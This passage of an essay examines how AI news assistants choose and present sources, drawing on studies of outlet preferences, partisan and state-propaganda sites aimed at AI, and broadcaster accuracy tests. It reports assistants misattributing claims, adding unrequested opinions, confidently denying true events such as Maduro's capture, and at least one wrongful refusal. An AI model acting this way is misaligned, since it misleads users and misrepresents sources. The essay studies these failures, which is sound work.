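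A paywall doesn't keep a story out of an assistant's answers either. Bridgman and Owen found that the models covered 64% of paywalled articles and 70% of free ones. In most cases the models retrieved a free version from elsewhere, but the logs showed that they sometimes cited the paywalled address itself. When an assistant relies on a free version, the outlet that did the original reporting may get neither the reader nor the credit, even if the answer accurately names the source it used.

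Ranking narrows the range further. Tobitt reports that, on average, 34% of a tool's citations to journalism went to a single news brand, which was four times as prominent as the next. In the study of Google News during the 2016 US campaign, the top five organisations together received 49% of recommendations. The two studies covered different countries and kinds of link, but Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, reaches a similar conclusion about the readers that AI tools send to publishers. AI tools send far fewer readers than search, social media or news aggregators do, and they send a larger share of them to a few outlets.

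Concentration isn't always bad, since a gatekeeper would want a short list of good outlets. But contracts, blocking and ease of retrieval helped produce this list, and reliability may have had little to do with it. The favoured outlets also differ from tool to tool, and IPPR (2026) found that a tool's sourcing can change overnight. Users have no practical way to notice. Small publishers have more to lose. In UK Parliament's *The future of news*, a House of Lords committee warned that many may struggle to make money or reach consumers if generative search keeps growing, particularly those without licensing deals.

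OpenAI told IPPR that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of publicly available sources and displays links to them. That may be true across all its answers even if a user asking about a particular event gets only one newspaper's account. The range of sources within a single answer is what matters for the conduit.

### The model's own favourites

After a search returns pages, the model chooses which ones to rely on. The preferences that Khan and colleagues measured matter at this step. They tested twelve models from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek on two sets of outlets. The first had 20 outlets each from the American left, right and centre, including the New York Times, Breitbart and Reuters. The second compared American, European and Chinese outlets, such as Le Monde and Xinhua.

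The researchers had the models choose between matching stories under different outlets' names, and also asked them directly which of two outlets had higher journalistic standards. For both tests, they calculated what percentage of its comparisons each outlet won. If a model had no favourites, every outlet would win 50%.

The table shows the standard deviation of those percentages for the political set, which measures how far outlets typically were from 50%. With 60 outlets, the highest possible value is about 29 points, which a model would reach if it always followed one strict ranking of all the outlets.

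| Model | Asked about the outlets | Choosing between equivalent stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 29 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 29 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 21 |
| Phi-4 | 29 | 20 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 29 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-Llama | 21 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | 11 |

When asked directly, most of these models ranked outlets in a nearly fixed order. The outlet's name mattered less when the models had stories to read, but it still mattered a lot. For GPT-4.1-Nano, an outlet's chance of being chosen was typically about 21 percentage points away from even, although the competing stories meant the same thing. Some models also ranked outlets differently in the two tests, so a company can't learn its assistant's preferences just by asking it.

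In a second experiment, Khan and colleagues used real articles about 3,855 events on AllSides, a website that collects coverage from across the political spectrum. For each event, they gave the model one article from a left-leaning outlet, one from a right-leaning outlet and one from the centre, and asked it to pick the article that best met journalistic standards. They ran the experiment with the outlets' names hidden, shown, and swapped between articles.

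Showing the outlets' names substantially changed which articles the models picked, and most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. Models still tended to choose an article with a right-leaning perspective when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. In an audit that only counted choices, some of this preference for outlets would therefore look like a preference for left-leaning content.

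Instructing the models to judge only an article's balance and evidence mostly failed to remove the preference, and sometimes strengthened it. A company therefore can't stop a model from exercising editorial judgment by telling it not to.

Other instructions worked better. When the researchers had GPT-4.1-Nano choose between Amazon sellers, telling it to prioritise price raised how often it picked the cheapest offer from 48.4% to 70%. It may be easier to give a model something to look for than to make it ignore what it already associates with a name. For news, a similar instruction would be to prefer an outlet whose reporter was at the scene, or a court ruling over an article about it. The Amazon result makes this worth trying, but it might not work for news.

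Khan and colleagues take no position on whether these preferences are good or bad. Preferring Reuters to an unknown website is what a careful reader would do. But the preferences don't follow any consistent standard. Models responded differently to an outlet described as "established in" a certain year than to one described by the equivalent age. Some favoured outlets with fewer followers. The rankings also weren't explained by how often outlets' names appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. Fox News appeared often and ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high.

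### Partisan sites that look like local papers

If a model recognises outlets by name, someone can choose a name to exploit that. Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024) reports that by June 2024 NewsGuard had counted at least 1,265 American websites that had dark-money backing or posed as local news for political purposes, compared with 1,213 daily local newspapers. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) describes one such site, the California Courier. Its Facebook page promises statewide and local news and says "Our mission is transparency", but its website gives no information about its owners.

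NewsGuard analysts tested how often chatbots cite partisan news sites and published the results in Politico on 25 September 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that the analysts gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, and collected 168 answers. At least one partisan site appeared as a source in 81 of them, or 48.2%. A chatbot told the user that a cited site was partisan in only one answer. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

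ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 70.8% of its answers, Copilot and Perplexity in 54.2%, Claude in 50%, Gemini in 41.7%, Meta AI in 37.5% and Grok in 29.2%. The chatbots averaged 24 answers each, so the gap between Claude and Copilot is a single answer, but the gap between ChatGPT and Grok is large enough to take seriously.

NewsGuard sells source ratings, including a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays them inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it benefits when people worry about chatbots' sources. The prompts also concerned topics that the partisan sites had an interest in covering, so the audit doesn't show that half of all answers about elections rely on such sites. It also measured citations rather than errors, and a partisan site can report a candidate's speech accurately. The finding that the chatbots almost never disclosed the affiliation is more robust, because it doesn't depend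 on how the analysts chose their questions.

Alaska's Senate race shows why readers need to know who is behind a source. The Alaska Independent, whose owners registered its website on 30 May 2026, belongs to American Independent Media, a left-leaning publisher. One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, backs the Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, a local news outlet unconnected to the Alaska Independent, reported who was behind both publications. A conduit that wrote "according to the Alaska Independent" would be following its own rule, but most readers would assume it was citing a local newspaper. A transparent authority could still cite the article, but would also say who publishes it.

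The audit also found left-leaning partisan sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more frequently during the period, which may account for the difference without any bias in the models. Even so, an assistant that passes on whatever is available can give one side more space just because that side published more. To even out the numbers, the assistant would have to classify outlets by their politics, a judgment this approach was supposed to avoid.

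### Pages written for machines

An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, argues that state-backed outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media and tailor their pages to search engines, often mainly to get false claims into AI models rather than to reach human readers. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages.

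Such pages may affect the next model's answers if a developer includes them in training data, and they can affect an answer much sooner if a search engine indexes them. NewsGuard's Sadeghi told the Miami Herald columnist Oppenheimer that Russia and Iran had created hundreds of fake websites posing as local news outlets. In NewsGuard's 2025 audit, models sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian imitations, according to Axios.

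A case from the 2026 midterms shows how quickly this can happen. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, someone posted a video that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published two weeks later, reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video. A new video would not have been in the models' training data, so the tools most likely found the claims through search.

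There is also good evidence that seeding does not give propagandists general control over assistants. In the July test, NPR checked the answers' sources against several databases of state-controlled and state-aligned media. The AI answers cited such sites about as often as ordinary search engines linked to them. If the propaganda were especially effective on AI models, they would probably cite it more often than search engines do.

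The design of the product mattered too. The chatbots did better than ordinary search results, but the AI summaries above those results did worse. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, while Microsoft Bing's usually failed to. All of these products had access to much the same web, so much of the difference must come from how each one selects and weighs pages. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. This is a reasonable point about overall accuracy, but people who ask such questions have often just come across the rumour.

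Propaganda seems to do the most harm where there is little else to read. In a working paper, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. NPR also found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. This doesn't prove that those sources misled Claude, because when only state media have covered a story, Claude is more likely to cite them and the story is also harder to check.

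These results suggest that an assistant should consider how many independent outlets have covered a claim before relying on any of them. They also give fact-checkers a reason to publish early, since Wack and others found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data.

It is sometimes right to cite state media. When NPR and NewsGuard asked how many people had signed an online petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. That is better than repeating the figures or leaving out where they came from. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* counts a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet as a flaw. This rule works when the citation supports a factual claim, but it would be wrong when the answer cites the outlet to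 show who started a rumour.

### Whether source ratings solve the problem

A source rating is a score or label for how reliable an outlet is. An AI company could use these ratings to exclude unreliable outlets or rank reliable ones higher. According to Pew Research Center, NewsGuard is launching a news chatbot that uses only sources it has rated as reliable, cites them with prominent links, and shares revenue with them.

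Ratings have an advantage over the model preferences that Khan and colleagues found, which are unwritten and give a disfavored outlet no way to appeal. A rating firm can publish its criteria, explain its scores and correct them. It can also find out who owns a site, which the chatbots in the midterm audit almost never told their users. Ratings would be particularly useful against sites that imitate real newspapers, because that deception concerns the outlet itself.

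Source ratings are less useful for judging individual stories. News.com.au had a perfect NewsGuard score when it advanced the false claim about a Chinese military plane in Iran. The right source also depends on the question, which a single score can't reflect. A finance ministry's website is the best evidence of what the ministry says but poor evidence of whether those statements are true.

The company also has to decide how to treat new outlets that no one has rated yet. If it excludes them, it keeps out future sites like the Alaska Navigator, but also new local papers with good reporters. If it admits them, partisan groups can keep getting in by registering new names. Either policy is an editorial choice that the company has to make, even if it uses a rating firm.

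An AI company that relies on source ratings mostly hands the judgment to the rater. Raters have interests too, and when a firm shares revenue with the outlets it approves, its scores affect which outlets get paid. Some politicians also accuse rating firms of bias. Moving the judgment is still an improvement if the rater's reasons are public and the AI company can be held to its choice of rater, because users and publishers then have something specific to dispute.

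An assistant that uses ratings still has to weigh the evidence for each claim. It should prefer sources that were in a position to know, search for denials as well as reports, and count several articles based on one dispatch as one source. In the finance minister example, the partisan website only repeated the news agency's account of the resignation, so it added no evidence and would have added none even with a higher rating.

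## Deciding what to state as fact

Once an assistant has chosen its sources, it has to decide how to present their claims. It can attribute a doubtful claim to whoever made it without judging it, as the neutral conduit would, or say whether the claim is true, as the transparent authority would. A correct judgment helps the user more than attribution alone, but a wrong one does more harm, so the choice depends partly on how often assistants get the facts right.

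### Four ways to present a claim

An assistant can assert a claim in its own voice, attribute it to a source, report that people dispute it, or call it false. For the question about the finance minister, the options look like this:

| Option | What the assistant would write | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Assert | The finance minister has resigned. | The report turns out to be wrong |
| Attribute | A news agency, citing two unnamed officials, reports that the minister has resigned. | The assistant has good reason to doubt the report and doesn't mention it |
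| Report a dispute | A news agency reports the resignation, and the ministry denies it. | One side has much better evidence |
| Call it false | The finance minister has not resigned. | The assistant has only failed to find confirmation |

At 11:05 the assistant had one report citing unnamed sources and one denial. That was enough to attribute the claim that the minister had resigned or to report a dispute, but not to state the resignation as fact or call it false. If the minister confirms the resignation at noon, the assistant should state it as fact. Readers take attribution as a hint about how far to trust a claim, so continuing to write "according to a news agency" would suggest doubt where there is none.

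### The case for giving a verdict

An accurate attribution can still spread a falsehood. According to NewsGuard, the Telegraph's false story about a Chinese military cargo plane in Iran concerned flights by Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline, which denied the story and cited its own real-time tracking data. An assistant that wrote "the Telegraph reports" would have been accurate but would have left most readers with a false belief. Adding the airline's denial would have helped, but readers would also have needed to know that Cargolux had better data than the people spreading the rumour.

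Attribution can also produce false balance. If an answer gives each side of a dispute one sentence, a user who knows nothing else about it will probably conclude that the matter is open. Anyone facing an embarrassing fact can easily exploit this by denying it, because an assistant that only relays claims will include the denial beside the evidence. In June 2026, Russia shelled the thousand-year-old Pechersk Lavra monastery in Kyiv, and pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine. An answer that reported both accusations with correct attribution would have given those accounts much of what they wanted.

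Some questions can't be answered neutrally. "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" has a loaded premise, meaning it takes a false or contested claim for granted. An assistant must either accept the claim by discussing Ukraine's possible motives or judge it by correcting the question. OpenAI favours giving a verdict in its Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. As quoted by NPR, the rules call for evidence-based information from reliable sources, with emphasis on the positions that have "the strongest scientific support".

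### Apple's altered headlines

An assistant can change a story even when it isn't choosing between sources or judging claims. In late 2024, Apple offered an iPhone feature that summarized alerts from news apps and displayed the summaries under the outlet's name. One summary of BBC alerts stated that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. This was false, and the BBC had not reported it. Another summary stated that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested, when the original New York Times alert was about a warrant for his arrest. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025.

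The software had the simplest version of the conduit's job, since it didn't have to find sources or settle disputes. But to shorten a sentence it had to choose which words to drop, and dropping "warrant" turned a legal step into an event that never happened. The attribution made the Mangione error worse, because readers had good reason to think the BBC had reported the shooting. A transparent authority also has to summarise and can make the same mistake, but the episode weakens the claim that a conduit avoids error by not exercising judgment.

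### The case against giving a verdict

Opponents of verdicts point out that assistants make many mistakes and rarely sound unsure. An error in an assistant's own verdict is also harder to trace than an error it attributes to a source. If an assistant cites the Telegraph and the Telegraph is wrong, the user at least knows where to look for a correction.

A wrong verdict, like a bad ranking of outlets, is more serious when it reaches more people. An assistant can give the same wrong verdict to millions of users, without a rival newsroom's version beside it from which they could see that the claim is uncertain.

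Fact-checks can also do harm when most of them are correct. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) describes an experiment in which people judged political headlines with the help of a language model's fact-checks. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, yet its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas human fact-checks did. When the model wrongly labelled a true headline as false, people believed the headline less. Hedging also misled people, who believed false headlines more when the model's verdict was uncertain. A better model than this early one would make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones would presumably still mislead people.

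People who want assistants to give verdicts can argue that users can catch an assistant's mistakes if it shows its reasons. That depends on how well users can check the answers, and a large study by public broadcasters suggests they can't do it well.

### What 271 journalists found

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* with the BBC and published it in October 2025. In late May and early June of that year, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They took the questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and did not design them to trick the assistants. Then 271 journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers without knowing which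 assistant had written each one.

They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy in 20% and missing context in 14%. For accuracy, an issue was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. In total, 81% of the answers had at least a minor issue.

The table shows the share of each assistant's answers that had a significant issue. The quotations row covers only answers that contained quotations, and the added opinion row covers only answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's material.

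| Type of issue | Gemini | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 76% | 37% | 36% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 72% | 15% | 24% | 15% |
| Facts, apart from quotations | 14% | 18% | 20% | 16% |
| Quotations | 20% | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Missing context | 13% | 23% | 10% | 10% |
| Added opinion | 11% | 3% | 4% | 7% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result, but the lowest rate of factual errors outside quotations. Most of its failures concerned sourcing. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and it made wrong or unverifiable claims about its sources in 54%, often by writing "according to" a broadcaster. The test may have encouraged this, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without using its work. Without Gemini, the share of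 answers with a significant issue falls from 45% to about 34%.

Many factual errors came from old information. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in late May 2025, weeks after Leo XIV succeeded him. Copilot's answer also gave the date of Francis's death. Assistants did best on simple facts that weren't changing. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of those about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake and 48% of those about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

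Other errors came from misstating who had made a claim or whether it was disputed. Copilot gave the White House's explanation of its tariffs as fact, though several economists had refuted it. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, when SVT had only reported what critics said. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that the broadcaster had said he did not. The journalists found significant problems with distinguishing opinion from fact in 6% of all answers.

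The assistants also added opinions of their own, which was a significant issue in 6% of the answers that referred to a broadcaster's material. ChatGPT, for example, described Trump's methods for setting tariffs as "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word.

The findings on overconfidence weaken the case for verdicts the most. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, including extra questions that some broadcasters had added. Copilot was wrong to refuse one about a doctor accused of abusing patients, which was among the biggest news stories in Norway. But the journalists were more concerned about the questions that assistants should have answered with "we don't know". One BBC journalist complained that Gemini offered an explanation when a good reporter would have described the limits of what was known.

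Overconfidence could also lead an assistant to reject a true premise. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that none had been and suggested the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station after a fault in their spacecraft extended an eight-day mission. Few users would check such an answer thoroughly, since journalists in the study reported that checking a single response could take several hours. Showing sources and reasons is therefore a weaker safeguard than the authority's defenders hope, at least for long answers.

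### Reading the broadcasters' figures

Assistants were already improving. The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and in its own results the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. Significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, mostly because Gemini's rate fell from 46% to 25%. ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. Problems with separating fact from opinion fell from 12% to 3%. The comparison uses only 362 answers from the first round and 237 from the second. It may also understate the progress, because the first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity.

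These figures describe products from mid-2025. ChatGPT's free version then ran on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI had already replaced when the study came out. The EBU (2025) said in a press release that the broadcasters were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But the EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), and no repeat seems to have appeared. More recent tests, such as Forum AI's on elections, suggest that errors remain common on some subjects.

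The journalists' employers also have a stake in the findings. DW, one of the participating broadcasters, reports that the EBU is pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, digital services and media pluralism. The EBU has also joined a campaign, "Facts In: Facts Out", that calls on AI companies to take more responsibility for how their products handle news. Another participant, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names would have stopped journalists from favouring one company, but not from judging all of them harshly. Individual broadcasters found significant issues in 26% to 67% of answers, a range that may reflect differences in strictness as well as in language.

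The journalists also didn't rate their own organisations' stories by the same criteria, so the 45% figure can't show how much worse assistants are than a newsroom. The study's detailed examples are more useful than that figure for deciding how an assistant should present a claim, because they show errors that anyone can recognise.

### Fifteen false stories, six chatbots

Newer assistants did well on a narrower task. In a test published in August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard questioned six chatbots and four search engines about 15 false stories from foreign propaganda. They asked each system two questions per story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true.

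In *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that the chatbots failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 answers, or about 7%, while the search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages of results, or 15%. The AI summaries above the results did worse than the ordinary links, but there were only 62 summaries because the search engines did not produce one for every question.

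Every chatbot rejected the claim that Ukraine had bombed the monastery. Gemini also attributed the claim to a Russian disinformation campaign meant to deflect blame. Both answers were right, and an assistant that only relayed what others reported would have had trouble giving either.

An assistant with good evidence that a claim is false should say so at the start of its answer. The chatbots avoided outright failure more often than they gave a good answer. About three-quarters of their answers counted as debunks, meaning that they challenged the story at the beginning, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion, but roughly 30 others were muddled. Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France wrongly credited the story to Le Point and didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Morgan Wack told NPR that a caveat is not much of an excuse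 if the user has to scroll past repeated disinformation to reach it.

Google disputed the method, arguing that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" responses still gave useful context and links. That may be true for someone who reads the whole response, but a summary at the top of a page is meant to save people from reading further. After NPR shared the questions that Bing's summaries had failed, Microsoft took the cautious gatekeeper's approach and stopped generating summaries for those particular questions.

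There are better reasons for caution about the results. With only 15 stories, one or two difficult ones could change the rates a lot. One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have made search look worse on questions about Ukraine. More importantly, every question concerned a false story, so an assistant that called everything false would have earned a perfect score. The test therefore shows that chatbots can reject false stories, but not that they can tell them from surprising true ones.

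Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, give some support to Google's point about rarity. They tested five prominent models and found much lower rates of Kremlin-aligned answers than earlier small studies suggested, especially for questions that resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine. Most people asking about the war probably don't get propaganda. People checking a rumour they have just seen run a greater risk, and they also most need a verdict.

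### The first hours of a story

Assistants are best at rejecting falsehoods that someone has already refuted. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) contrasts two of NewsGuard's tests. Asked about the massacre of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, every leading chatbot except DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity. But several repeated a made-up story that Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 pilot, had died in a Russian missile strike. The Danish military said it had no such instructor. Journalists had covered Bucha extensively in many languages, while hardly anyone except Russian state media had written about the pilot. Researchers call a subject with so little reliable information a data void.

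In *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, Wack and colleagues examined whether AI models reject false stories more often when fact-checkers have debunked them. They tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight known influence operations and collected 2,268 responses. Of these, 81% rejected the fabrication, 3% repeated it, and 16% left it unclear whether the story was true. The models rejected stories 93% of the time when at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked them, compared with 76% when none had checked them.

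Vague answers were about five times as common as answers that repeated the disinformation. This supports the transparent authority, since the stories were known to be false and a clear verdict would have been correct. Fact-checks may not explain the whole gap between 93% and 76%, because fact-checkers tend to choose stories that have spread widely, and other journalists may have covered those stories too. But Wack and colleagues found that models used the specific vocabulary of fact-checks published before their training ended, which suggests that fact-checks had at least some effect of their own.

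In the first hours of a story, there is usually no fact-check, and the model's training data contains nothing about the event. The 76% is therefore a better guide than the 93% to how models handle a new rumour. Even 76% may be too high, because some of the unchecked stories had been around long enough for other reporting to accumulate. Timing also helps explain the errors in NewsGuard's audits, since according to NewsGuard, models begin to cite debunks and reliable reports as these appear online.

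Better search can help an assistant find a refutation sooner, but only once someone has written it. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had examined. Web search helped some models much more than others, while giving the models relevant summaries of PolitiFact's articles greatly improved their accuracy. This shows that a model can apply a verdict journalists have already reached, which is useful for recurring rumours, but not that it can judge a claim no one has investigated.

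Early figures cause a related problem because they may still circulate after better ones are available. Just after the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, the US Geological Survey's model gave a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. In the broadcasters' study, Perplexity later reported this range as officially unconfirmed figures, as if it were a body count. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE, quoted by the EBU, suggested that assistants should have given the forecast with its probability. They should also have given its date and put the latest official count first.

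A vague answer about a known fabrication is a failure, but uncertainty is often the correct answer about a new report. The assistant has to make clear which case applies. "Nobody has confirmed this yet" and "investigators have checked this and found it false" are both judgments about the evidence, and an assistant that writes "this claim is disputed" in both cases hides the difference from the user.

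An assistant can be useful before all the facts are known. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about recent events, including the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, even without a large body of corrections. In the Kirk case, the AI relied heavily on what was already known about the shooter and the motive. The researchers suggest that people were easier to persuade because their beliefs were not yet firmly held.

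This is a good argument for answering early, but not for judging every early claim true or false. The AI could point out that a conspiracy theory lacked evidence without knowing everything that had happened. To call a breaking news report false, an assistant needs evidence against the report, and in the first hours it may have none. The assistant should state as fact what several independent sources have established, attribute other claims to their sources, and give the time of its latest information.

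### Denying the capture of Nicolás Maduro

In January 2026, two assistants denied a major event that had just happened. US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. He later pleaded not guilty in New York (Dirga, 2026, *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos*). Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time on the day of the raid, WIRED asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, which quotes the WIRED story, ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied it and suggested that any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation.

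WIRED called such errors expected behaviour, because a model's knowledge stops at its training cutoff. The cutoff was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT that WIRED used. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) rejects this explanation. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so ChatGPT more likely failed to search the first time.

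Assistants don't search for every question, because searching is slow and expensive. Companies automate the decision to search and don't disclose how it is made. Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which may have led it to use less computing power on the answer. CJR argues that failing to search for a simple question about current events is a defect in a product advertised as having live search, and that users shouldn't have to anticipate it.

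CJR is right that the assistants should have searched, but denying the raid was a separate error. The raid happened after the model's cutoff, so without a search the model had no information about it. That didn't require it to tell the user that the raid hadn't happened. Anthropic addresses this error by instructing Claude to neither confirm nor deny events after its cutoff when it cannot search. An assistant following that rule would have been unhelpful about Maduro, but it would not have called a true report false.

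The two denials resemble the good answers about the monastery, because in both cases an assistant told the user that the premise of a surprising question was wrong. A company that trains or tests its assistant only on false premises may encourage it to reject true ones, so tests on breaking news should include both. The aftermath of the raid would make a good example, because AI-generated pictures of Maduro's arrest spread widely online, and a correct answer had to confirm the arrest while identifying the pictures as fake.

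An assistant should therefore need more evidence to call a claim false than to call it unconfirmed. It should first search and find something that contradicts the claim, such as a reliable record or a credible denial from someone in a position to know. The Russian shelling of the monastery met that standard. ChatGPT had no such evidence about Maduro, only training data that ended 16 months before the raid.

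## Wording the answer fairly

An answer can have every fact right and still favour one side. This problem comes up much more often than open partisanship, because few users ask an assistant to take sides. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations in Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%. Declining to recommend a candidate is easier than being fair in the far more numerous answers about new laws, candidates' records and the day's news.

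### How an accurate answer can be slanted

Slant is easiest to see in the choice of terms. Opponents of the American tax on large inheritances call it the "death tax", but its legal name is the estate tax, so an assistant can use that. Immigration terms are harder to choose, because "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented immigrants" describe much the same people, and each phrase sounds partisan to many who use the other. An assistant that stays close to its sources' wording takes on the slant of whichever source it happened to read.

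Order matters too, since readers tend to take the first sentence as the news and the rest as qualification. An answer about the finance minister could begin with the denial:

> The finance ministry denies that the minister has resigned. A news agency, citing two unnamed officials, reported a resignation this morning.

Or it could begin with the report:

> The finance minister resigned this morning, two unnamed officials told a news agency. The ministry denies it.

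If a minister is reported to have resigned and the ministry denies it, the order in which an answer gives the report and the denial can change the impression it leaves, even though the facts are the same. Putting the denial first makes the resignation look like a rumour that the ministry has put to rest, while putting the report first makes the ministry look evasive. The assistant can avoid favouring either impression by opening with the state of the evidence, for example "Nobody has confirmed whether the minister has resigned."

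Uneven demands for proof are harder to notice, because each sentence seems reasonable by itself:

> A news agency reports that the minister has resigned, but it relies on anonymous officials and has published no documents. The ministry has made clear that the minister remains in office.

The ministry hasn't published any documents either. The assistant examines the agency's evidence but accepts the ministry's word, and the phrase "made clear" presents a denial as a fact. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of asymmetric attribution among the subtler ways an answer can fail to be neutral. Its rules for judging answers come with substitution tests. A simple one here would be to check whether the assistant would still have asked only the agency for documents if the ministry had announced the resignation and the agency had denied it.

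Omission is harder still to catch, because the reader would have to know what is missing. If an assistant reports that burglaries rose 10% this year but leaves out that they had halved over the previous five years, a fact-checker will find nothing false in the answer. Mr. Gates's paper did something similar when it covered the Mindszenty trial without mentioning that a cardinal had questioned the sourcing.

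An assistant can also introduce its own slant while correcting someone else's. When a user asks why Ukraine bombed the monastery in Kyiv, the assistant should say that Russia shelled it. If it adds that Ukraine always protects religious sites, it replaces a false claim with a sweeping one that the user didn't ask about and that it hasn't checked. Similarly, if a user asks why the "corrupt" finance minister resigned and the assistant has found no evidence of corruption, it should say so without concluding that the minister is honest.

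### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic's constitution covers most of these problems in one paragraph. Askell and colleagues want people of every political persuasion to regard Claude as fair, and to be right about that, since an assistant could win everyone's approval by flattering each user's views. By default, Claude should lean towards balanced information on political questions, use neutral terms "where possible", and generally not offer unsolicited political opinions. It should also give the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and remain accurate and comprehensive on politically sensitive topics.

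Balance and accuracy can conflict. Claude's constitution addresses this by calling for multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". Under that rule, an assistant should give both sides of whether a tax is fair, but not of whether a president won an election that courts and officials have settled. The rule is sensible, but Claude must still decide whether a consensus exists, and people who reject a consensus often deny that there is one.

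Under the rule against unsolicited opinions, Claude shouldn't volunteer a verdict like ChatGPT's "simplistic, even flawed" on Donald Trump's tariff method. But leaving out the economists who had refuted the White House's explanation would mislead the user. The assistant should report the economists' objection, name some of them and explain their reasoning, which is more informative than a verdict.

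Anthropic puts similar rules in Claude's system prompt. According to Fortune (2025), Claude is meant to avoid persuasive rhetoric and be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a political view so well that people who hold it would recognise it as their own. Anthropic also trains Claude to behave this way. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* objects that the training rewards answers which mention respect for "the importance of traditional values and institutions", and describes this as an adjustment to US political demands. A single phrase isn't enough evidence for that claim. Rewarding the phrase would be a slant if the training rewarded no comparable phrases from the left, or if Claude added it to answers where it wasn't relevant.

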